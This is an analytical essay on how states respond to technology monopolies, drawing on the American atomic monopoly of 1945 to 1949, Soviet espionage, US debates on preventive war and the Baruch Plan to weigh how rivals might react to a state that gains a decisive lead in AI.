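# How states react to a technology monopoly: lessons from the bomb, satellites and chips for an AI hegemon

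## Technology monopolies and the three questions they raise

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. Other governments had to decide whether to build their own, rely on American protection, or ask for a share in controlling the bomb. The Soviet Union, which already had a bomb project, completed it and ended the monopoly. Strategists now ask how governments would react if one country took a comparable lead in artificial intelligence and became an AI hegemon, able to use that lead to set terms for other states. Several American companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all mental tasks. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), rivals who feared such a hegemon might accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent its rise.

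A technology monopoly is a period in which one state alone holds a technology that others regard as vital, or can deny them access to it. The technology need not be a weapon. The United States had a monopoly of sorts in satellite navigation when foreign ships and aircraft relied on GPS and Washington could degrade the signal. A chokepoint is an input or service that others need and that one state, or a few, can cut off. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government can deny them to a customer by refusing an export licence.

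States can respond to a monopoly in several ways. Substitution means building one's own version to avoid depending on the state that controls the original, as the European Union did with its Galileo navigation satellites. Balancing means building up one's own power, or allying with others, to offset a stronger state. Western European governments balanced against the Soviet Union when they joined the United States in NATO in 1949. Preventive action means sabotaging or attacking a rival before it becomes stronger, as Israel did when its aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

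Preventive action often grows out of a commitment problem. A rising state cannot easily make a credible promise not to use its future strength, because nobody will be able to hold it to that promise. Even if a government about to gain an unstoppable weapon sincerely vows never to threaten its neighbour, the neighbour still has a reason to strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every mental field. They think preventive war is especially plausible where a rival "will not, or cannot, credibly pre-commit" to not dominating others.

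### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

The usual term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Later writers put more weight on permanence. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a holder that can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. A technology monopoly can fall well short of such an advantage, as the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 did.

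The argument that AI could go further starts with AI research itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems eventually do most of the work of improving AI, and human researchers no longer limit the speed of progress. If chips or energy then run short, AI helps to design and produce better chips. A country's rate of progress now depends on the quality of its best AI, so the leader pulls ahead faster and faster. It applies its AI to drone swarms, missile defence and cyberattacks on an enemy's means of retaliation, until it can disarm any opponent cheaply. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essays did much to spread this view, thinks a lead of a few months could be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026)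 notes that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, which it describes as arguably the early stages of AI improving itself.

Suppose two countries improve their AI according to the same law, in which the speed of improvement depends only on how good the AI already is, and one country is six months behind. That country will follow the leader's path and stay exactly six months behind. The feedback from better AI to faster progress changes only how large a capability lead six months gives. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4. If it doubles every month, the factor is 64. The advantage can therefore become decisive without the lag growing, but the lag has to last until the leader has done something irreversible.

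Copying makes it harder for the lag to last. A competitor can use the same access as paying customers to train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. A state with good spies can steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level holds off the best-resourced states.

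The record so far fits the sceptics, since the lead has persisted without becoming a runaway one. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. These figures cover only models that companies have released, though, and the leaders have far more computing power. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese firms Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If AI does more of the research, and needs chips to do it, that difference could lengthen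 the lag again.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that the AI leader could escape nuclear retaliation only with a first strike that destroys everything the other side could fire back, or with a nearly perfect defence. For the first strike, the leader would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The defence would have to stop more than missiles, since a frightened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a minuscule economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's, yet has not given up its weapons despite American advantages in warheads and wealth.

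The most serious reply to Fearon is that a nuclear deterrent may take too long to modify. Work on the first Columbia-class submarine, the next generation of American missile boats, formally began in 2020 and should end in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that any modification could arrive fast enough if AI discovered a weakness in such a system. But an essay published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, expects AI to help the side that is hiding as well as the side that is searching, for example with underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature. Rendall and colleagues are warier of such predictions, and compare human guesses about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection and argues that if we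 can credit AI with any power that physics allows, the only rational course is to try to destroy all work on it at once, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

Fearon's argument seems stronger for the next few years. The obstacles he describes already exist, while the reply depends on a breakthrough in detection that nobody has demonstrated. But he assumes that a rival would see the danger in time to disperse and hide its weapons, and a very fast acceleration would make that less likely.

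Short of a disarming strike, great superiority often achieves less than people expect. Mateusz, in a 2025 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that a dominating AI is possible in principle from the claim that the United States could get one soon under current conditions. He notes that America was stronger by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and influence, which could sometimes be unworkable.

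Other governments will act on what they believe, however, and they may believe Aschenbrenner. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that fear of an imminent disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a small table to show how beliefs of this kind drive a race. As advocates of racing see it, a state that races alone gets 4, two restrained states get 3 each, two racing states get 2 each, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3, because the prize is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the strict sense, since racing now ties with restraint against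 a restrained rival (3 against 3) and still beats it against a racing one (1 against 0). A state's choice therefore depends on whether it expects the other to race, and the other state is watching its conduct too.

### Three questions to put to each monopoly

1. Does open pursuit of advantage speed up rivals?
2. Does it invite sabotage or attack?
3. Can commitments to share make a leader acceptable?

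Contributors to the same volume disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks the pace itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Neither view settles whether a leader's announcements make others move faster than they otherwise would.

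MAIM, an existing proposal on the question of sabotage, would have rival powers deter each other from a bid for dominance by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. Past cases matter here because they can show whether states that feared a monopoly attacked it and, if not, what held them back.

A sharing commitment is a promise by the leading state to give others access to its technology, a share of the benefits or a say in how it is controlled. It reassures other states only if it is a credible commitment, one they believe because the leader could not break it or would lose too much by doing so. The firmest kind is a foreclosure guarantee, a step that removes the leader's ability to do what others fear. For example, a supplier could scrap the equipment it would need to cut customers off, rather than just promise not to use it.

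A past case can answer these questions only if we compare the rival's response with what it was already doing. The Soviet bomb project began before Hiroshima, so the American lead can explain at most the change in its priority and pace after August 1945. Mateusz's claim that the Manhattan Project and the bombings of Japan caused the Soviet Union to build its arsenal is therefore too strong. The same test applies to a satellite system or a chip factory that the rival had planned before the leader did anything provocative.

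How much a state gives up in reacting also matters. A diplomatic protest takes little effort and shows little, but a government that spends billions to duplicate a service it could have had for free has shown that it took the risk of a cutoff seriously. What the leading state should conclude also depends on who bears the burden. If the rival bears all of it, the leading state may reasonably carry on, but if the leading state loses customers, allies or influence, those losses are a result of its own policy.

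### The quarrel over nuclear analogies

Most writers who look to history for guidance on AI look to the bomb. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) collected 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, covering the early governance of a new technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software, develops quickly, is hard to verify, and is led by private firms, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies a vocabulary for deterrence and arms races, makes it possible to discuss bold proposals, and shows what will not work, which the differences can even make clearer.

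That defence is sound for generating ideas but weaker for prediction. Predicting how a rival would react to an AI hegemon requires knowing which features of the nuclear case produced the reaction, and a single case is not enough to show that. Hatz reports this complaint and the point that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Looking at several technologies reduces the first problem but not the second.

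In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concludes that the right model depends on the kind of AI. The nuclear model may suit systems that pose serious risks, need large resources and have physical parts that inspectors can monitor. Minimal-risk AI looks more like the internet, and AI that is both accessible and dangerous looks more like genetic engineering. He advises caution about the encryption model.

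In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich draws on her history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, to argue that the past offers lessons but no blueprints. The future looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as AI does to policymakers now, and they took more than a decade after the Second World War to set up the agency. The line between peaceful and dangerous uses looks clear in hindsight, but most proliferation crises were about that line. She also observes that Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology was a bid to shape the new world order, which is a reason to ask what the leader gains from any commitment to share.

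Four differences between AI and the bomb could change how states react. The first is that AI progresses gradually. American and British weather aircraft detected the Soviet test of 1949 by collecting radioactive debris on paper filters, though some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe it, according to the Modern War Institute essay. No similar evidence will reveal when an AI programme crosses a threshold, and CNAS doubts that the arrival of AGI would be a distinct event. Rivals may therefore react too early, or never identify a moment that would justify a drastic step.

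Private firms own the leading AI models, whereas states held the dangerous nuclear technology of the 1950s. A government that promises to share AI may be promising something a company owns, and other countries may see a company's decision about its customers as an act of its government.

Models are also far easier to copy than a plutonium plant. This should make substitution easier and preventive attack less tempting, since a state that can catch up in months has less reason to risk a war. But a leading state that shares access to its models also gives away some of its lead.

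Finally, civilians depend on AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describe its civilian and military uses as deeply integrated and often functionally identical. If a country's hospitals and banks run on the leader's models, the leader can hurt them by switching off a service. Foreign hospitals and banks did not depend on the American bomb, so satellites and chips are closer precedents in this respect.

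## The American atomic monopoly and the Soviet response, 1945 to 1949

Before the United States started the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb, Soviet physicists were already working out what one would need. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that about ten kilograms of fissile material would be enough. Germany invaded that June, before they could publish, and the research stopped. In October a Soviet agent passed Moscow a secret British report which judged a bomb feasible within a few years. Moscow ignored it at first. The German army was closing in on the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible only in September 1942, after more reports had arrived, with the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is the standard history,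 tells this story in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

The project stayed small for the rest of the war. Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists (Shamberg 2001, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*). A year later the uranium mines of Soviet Central Asia had 565 workers, and donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore down from the mountains. In May 1945, after Germany's defeat, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for about 400 more people. Holloway thinks the whole effort then involved roughly a thousand people.

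### From Potsdam to the first Soviet test

On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Witnesses disagree about the reply. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it on Japan, the British foreign secretary Anthony Eden heard only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter saw him nod without speaking. Stalin knew what Truman meant because his spies had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb that month. The spies expected a yield of five kilotons, about a quarter of the real figure. Three Soviet participants later wrote that Stalin talked afterwards of speeding up the Soviet project.

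Holloway has found no sign that Stalin expected the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August. Stalin brought forward the Soviet entry into the war against Japan by 48 hours because he feared the war would end without him. On 20 August he signed a decree that put the bomb project under a Special Committee of nine men, chaired by Beria. The decree also created the First Chief Directorate to run the mines, plants and laboratories. No other department could interfere with the directorate or even ask what it was doing. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked.

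Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, with 45 tonnes of uranium and some 400 tonnes of graphite. A much larger reactor in the Urals, built to make plutonium, reached full power in June 1948, broke down repeatedly, and stood idle for repairs from January to March 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949.

By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project. About 200,000 of them were in eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany, and over 200,000 more worked in construction. These figures include expansion after the first test in 1949, but the project was growing well before then. Some 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, were building the Urals plutonium complex in 1947 and 1948, and uranium deliveries from eastern Europe rose from 60 tonnes in 1946 to 979 tonnes in 1949.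 The Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war and most of European Russia was in ruins, so these resources came at the expense of reconstruction.

### What the spies and the Smyth Report saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Khariton, who became the chief Soviet bomb designer, admitted in 1992 that the first Soviet bomb was a copy. Shamberg estimates that this saved the Soviets about a year. Burr (2009), introducing declassified documents on the 1949 test, estimates that Soviet spying as a whole saved them a year or two.

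Espionage seems to have saved the Soviets about a year or two, even though their plutonium arrived late and a finished design was useless without it. Fuchs told them about a property of plutonium that they could not have discovered in 1945, because they had none to examine. Reactor-made plutonium fissions spontaneously, so a simple bomb that fires one piece into another will blow itself apart too early. The Americans learned this in 1944 and needed about a year to develop a different design, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives. Without Fuchs, Soviet designers would probably have met the same problem only when their own reactors began to yield samples. Copying the design still took a great deal of work, because Kurchatov distrusted the intelligence and had it checked by experiment, and because the Soviets had to build their own plutonium industry.

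A lucky find of uranium may have mattered as much as Fuchs's information. In 1945 a Soviet team searching occupied Germany found about a hundred tonnes of uranium compounds, and Kurchatov estimated that this brought his first reactor forward by a year. That year cannot simply be added to the year saved by Fuchs's information, because the Soviets worked on the bomb design and the reactor at the same time.

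The United States also gave some information away. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, released the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official history of the project, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) recounts. Groves withheld technical details but let Smyth explain broadly which methods of making bomb material had worked. The Soviets translated the report with great care. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that a sentence in the first printing mentioned fission products that had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors. The next edition omitted the sentence, but the Russian translation included it word for word while claiming to follow that later edition.

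Nobody seems to have estimated how much time the Smyth Report saved the Soviets. Kurchatov already had better information from Fuchs, but he could show it to hardly anyone, and many of his colleagues believed that his insights came from intuition or from a parallel Soviet team. He could hand the published report to any engineer. My best guess is that it saved months, but I have little confidence in that.

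### What sped the Soviet programme up

The claim that the display of the bomb accelerated the Soviet programme conflates American possession of the bomb, its use on Japan, and the diplomacy Washington conducted with the bomb in the background. Possession alone had a weak effect. Stalin had known of British and American work since early in the war, and this led him to start a project but give it few resources. The war against Germany is enough to explain this until May 1945, but the request for 400 people came after the German surrender, when Soviet intelligence already had a detailed picture of the American bomb.

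Within two weeks of Hiroshima, a decree turned the Soviet project into a crash programme. The use of the bomb very probably prompted this, because the diplomatic disputes came too late to be the cause. On 18 August, only two days before the decree, Truman refused a Soviet request to occupy part of Japan, and the first quarrels with the bomb in the background followed in September. Hiroshima may not have been decisive in the long run, since Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case, but without it Stalin might have started the crash programme months or even years later.

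The United States pursued the bomb in secret. The Soviet Union, the one rival that found out, began racing only after it saw the weapon work. An AI leader might instead announce its ambitions years in advance, so this case is better evidence of how rivals respond to a demonstration of power than of whether announcing a goal speeds them up.

Historians disagree about why the United States used the bomb. In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), Gar Alperovitz argued that American leaders knew Japan could be brought to surrender without it, and used it largely to make the Soviet Union more manageable in Europe. Other historians reply that Truman mainly wanted to end the war quickly and that officials had long assumed they would use the bomb once they had it. Stalin would have reacted in the same way whether or not Alperovitz is right about Truman. In *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, an interview for the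 television series *American Experience*, Holloway, who studies the Soviet side, says that Stalin saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union and as an attempt to intimidate it.

Stalin reacted by becoming harder to deal with, because he thought one concession would invite demands for more. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, perhaps jokingly, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the stalling went on. Molotov did not budge, and Stalin urged him to stand firm.

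Stalin did retreat once, when he cancelled a landing on the Japanese island of Hokkaido two days before its planned date of 24 August 1945, after Truman refused to let Soviet forces occupy part of the island. Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, argues that Stalin wanted to keep the gains Roosevelt had promised him at Yalta and to preserve cooperation with Washington. On this reading, the bomb made Truman more confident in refusing, and he probably drew the wrong lesson when Stalin gave way.

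Historians also differ on how frightened Stalin was. Shamberg believes he feared blackmail and even a nuclear strike. Radchenko thinks Stalin wanted the bomb chiefly as a mark of great-power status, and quotes him telling the Polish communist leader in November 1945 that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars. Holloway says Stalin expected no war for twenty or thirty years. A remark that a Soviet mining director attributed to Stalin reconciles much of this. Stalin supposedly said that the Americans had only a few bombs but would have enough to dictate terms in about five years, and that the Soviet Union needed its own by then. He was worried about what the United States could do later, which is the commitment problem again. No American promise in 1945 could easily have settled that worry, though Washington hardly tried. Holloway found no substantive discussion of the bomb between the two governments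 until talks on the American plan for international control opened in June 1946.

### Why the monopoly bought so little

Stalin was right about the number of bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives these totals:

| Year | Bombs | Total yield (megatons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
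| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

Even the early totals overstate how many bombs the air force could have dropped. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. The air force had thought in September 1945 that it needed at least 123, and ideally 466 (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2012). In 1948 it had only around thirty aircraft modified to carry atomic bombs, and they would have had to fly from bases overseas.

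Soviet troops occupied eastern Germany. Soviet forces had shrunk from over eleven million to under three million by 1948, but American forces had shrunk faster. Western planners estimated that the Soviets had 175 divisions, many of which later turned out to be far below strength. In May 1949 a committee under the American general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but not to force a surrender, and thought that the Soviet army could still overrun much of western Europe.

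The Berlin blockade tested the monopoly directly. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had attacked Hiroshima, although the ones it sent could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept the blockade going for another ten months and lifted it in May 1949, after an Anglo-American airlift had kept the city supplied and a Western counter-embargo had hurt the Soviet zone.

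The monopoly may still have had some effect. Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes, and the bomb may be part of the reason, though Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to avoid war anyway. Burr argues that having his own bomb emboldened Stalin to approve North Korea's June 1950 invasion of the South. If so, the monopoly had been restraining him more than his conduct over Berlin suggested. Radchenko gives other causes as well, including Stalin's new alliance with communist China and his decision to stop caring about the Yalta settlement. The evidence fits the view that the monopoly discouraged open war but won few concessions. Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about later decades, arguing that no president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has thought nuclear dominance achievable or safe.

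### The 1953 estimate

Washington also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. Groves expected the Soviets to need twenty years to build a bomb, and Truman thought they never would, according to War on the Rocks. The CIA was closer in October 1946, when its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that their estimate became less accurate as they refined it. By July 1948 they were calling mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable one. The Soviets tested a bomb fourteen months later. The analysts had repeated their forecast five days before the test, and they did so again on 20 September 1949, after American aircraft had collected its fallout.

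Analysts expected a shortage of uranium to hold back the Soviet bomb program. The United States and Britain had tried to create a chokepoint by buying up most of the known high-grade ore abroad and restricting exports of equipment, and pre-war surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore of its own. But Soviet engineers learned to use ore with as little as one or two per cent uranium, and found large deposits in East Germany.

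Evidence that the policy was failing reached Washington before the first Soviet test. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tonnes of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tonnes a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal, and 30 tonnes was enough to produce up to 60 tonnes of uranium. The analysts concluded that the Soviets could not have that much ore, and did not change their estimate. They also relied on the American timetable, which did not account for German scientists, espionage, or the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

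Espionage explains only part of the error. If it saved the Soviets a year or two, they would otherwise have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still two or three years ahead of the forecast. The remaining error came from American assumptions about Soviet industry. Soviet leaders thought the programme was slow, since Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. The July 1948 American intelligence memorandum, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, mentions that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority.

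Leaders sometimes overestimate their rivals. In the late 1950s American officials thought the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did. The 1953 estimate shows that a leader can misjudge a rival's progress by years, even when it is watching the programme closely, and that controlling a key input can make the leader more confident without making it safer. A strategy that needs a lead of a particular length should allow for such errors, and one that counts on an AI lead of a few months has very little room for them.

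### The debate on preventive war

Some Americans and their allies wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if an untrustworthy country began to make atomic weapons, a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy that country's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Churchill, then in opposition, urged the West in October 1948 to force a settlement while it alone had the bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack, because he thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and would be far more destructive once it had nuclear weapons.

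The case for a preventive war rested on the prediction that war was certain to come, in which case it was better to fight while only one side had atomic weapons. Someone who accepted all the military assumptions could still reject that conclusion if they thought peace had a reasonable chance, since a preventive war would certainly kill millions of people to avoid a war that might never happen.

The debate over preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. In September the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The same month, Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.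 NSC 68, a government study calling for a huge military build-up in response to the Soviet bomb, had already rejected the idea in April. It argued that an atomic attack would not make Moscow surrender, that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that thinking about preventive war extended beyond a few hotheads. Senior officers and officials worried constantly about losing the American advantage, and the idea remained alive under Eisenhower. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that, if the arms race became unbearable, the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) considers several explanations for American restraint, including moral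 reluctance, the small stockpile, the Soviet hold over Europe and the belief that there was plenty of time.

The small stockpile explains well enough why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the first years, but not why it still held back in the early 1950s. The United States had 438 bombs in 1951 and 1,169 in 1953. Burr reports that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. By then American officials also no longer believed they had plenty of time. The remaining reasons for restraint were the threat to western Europe, the difficulty of finding secret Soviet sites, and an unwillingness to start a war, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Attacks on other countries' nuclear sites came decades later, against much weaker states.

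The United States, rather than the Soviet Union, debated a preventive attack in these years. The Soviet Union could not bomb the American plants, and it used its agents at Los Alamos to copy the bomb, not to sabotage it. Eisenhower formally settled the American debate at the end of 1954, when he approved a policy paper that ruled out preventive war and any act meant to provoke war. The United States then had about 1,700 nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had tested its first thermonuclear device sixteen months earlier.

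## The Baruch Plan: an offer to share control of atomic energy

Some Americans wanted to trade the atomic monopoly away rather than use it before it ended. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, proposed this to Truman on 11 September 1945, shortly before he retired. In December 1944 he had advised Roosevelt to give the Soviet Union no atomic information without a real concession, such as more freedom for Soviet citizens, and in July 1945 he still wanted to make that freedom a condition of cooperation. By September he thought Moscow would resent the demand so much that making it would reduce the chance of agreement (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*).

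Stimson thought it mattered much less whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to build a bomb than whether they would be willing partners once they had it. He warned that if the United States kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", they would grow more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb. He admitted that approaching Moscow meant gambling on Soviet good faith and might give the Soviets a bomb a little sooner.

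Stimson suggested that the United States stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also lock away its existing bombs, provided that none of the three countries used one without the consent of the other two. All three would share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. He did not mention inspection. He wanted the United States to propose this directly to Moscow, because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a plan from a conference of many small countries.

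The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, and some of those present thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviets the bomb itself. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, called the bomb "the property of the American people", according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. About 70 per cent of the public, and over 90 per cent of the congressmen polled, opposed sharing atomic secrets. Stimson also had supporters. The U.S. State Department's *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* includes a reply to Truman from one person at the meeting who was in thorough agreement. Truman told Stimson that he agreed with the approach, but on 3 October he named only Britain and Canada as partners for the first talks, and nobody made the direct offer to Moscow.

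The matter went to the United Nations instead. In Moscow in December 1945, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The Americans wanted it to proceed in stages, each building confidence for the next. According to Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), the Soviets accepted this mainly in return for a close tie between the commission and the Security Council, where they had a veto. The Americans and Soviets later disagreed over both the stages and the veto.

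### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting.

The consultants believed that inspection alone could not work. Most of the steps in making reactor fuel are also steps in making a bomb, so if every country ran its own mines and plants, inspectors would have to guess at each government's intentions. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any government caught running such a plant would be in breach, whatever it said the plant was for. The Authority would spread its plants among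 countries so that no state would have most of them if the scheme collapsed. A government that wanted a bomb would have to seize a plant, and the consultants thought it would then need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to prepare or attack.

The consultants' design included an unsound plan to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that the fuel could still produce power but not explode. They hoped the Authority could then safely lease it to individual countries. Groves and several scientists called the plan impractical soon after the report came out.

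The consultants had said almost nothing about how to get from an American monopoly to international ownership. Acheson's committee made them add a chapter on it. Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime science chief, pointed out that the United States had sent its troops home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army. Groves wanted the stages spelled out so that Americans would know where they stood if someone double-crossed them. The consultants feared that writing distrust into the plan would put off other countries, but thought someone else would write the chapter if they refused.

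*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) fixed only the plan's first step, in which the Authority would gain control of the world's uranium and thorium, and left the order of nearly everything else to negotiation. It accepted that American disclosures might shorten a rival's bomb project, perhaps by a year or so. It also said that if the plan collapsed halfway, the plants would still be on American soil and the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Acheson added in a covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date.

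### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for a report others had written. He brought in advisers from banking, and Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to keep working under him. He presented his version to the UN commission on 14 June.

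Baruch kept the Authority, the early survey of raw materials and the principle of stages. His main addition, in his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any state that illegally possessed a bomb, separated bomb material, seized one of the Authority's plants or obstructed its work. The consultants had deliberately left punishment out because they expected a serious violation to lead to war and thought governments should decide how to respond.

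Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. Baruch proposed removing the veto for atomic violations. He argued that a government that seized a plant could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for a long debate. American negotiators had insisted on the veto when they helped write the Charter, because Washington would not let other countries order its troops into action.

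Baruch also settled when the United States would give up its bombs, which Acheson had left open. The consultants had already allowed for a transition in which the United States kept its weapons for a time. Under Baruch's terms, it would stop making bombs only after governments had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and established punishments for breaking its rules. It would then dispose of its existing bombs and hand over its remaining production know-how.

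Baruch also dropped the requirement that the Authority own every mine and refinery, a change that attracted less attention. Private companies would have been able to keep much of that business under the Authority's supervision.

### Gromyko's answer and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by reversing the order. Governments would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of its taking effect. Each country would pass its own laws to punish violators. Two committees would then work on exchanging scientific information and on ways to ensure compliance, and the veto would stay. In July Gromyko told the commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in part.

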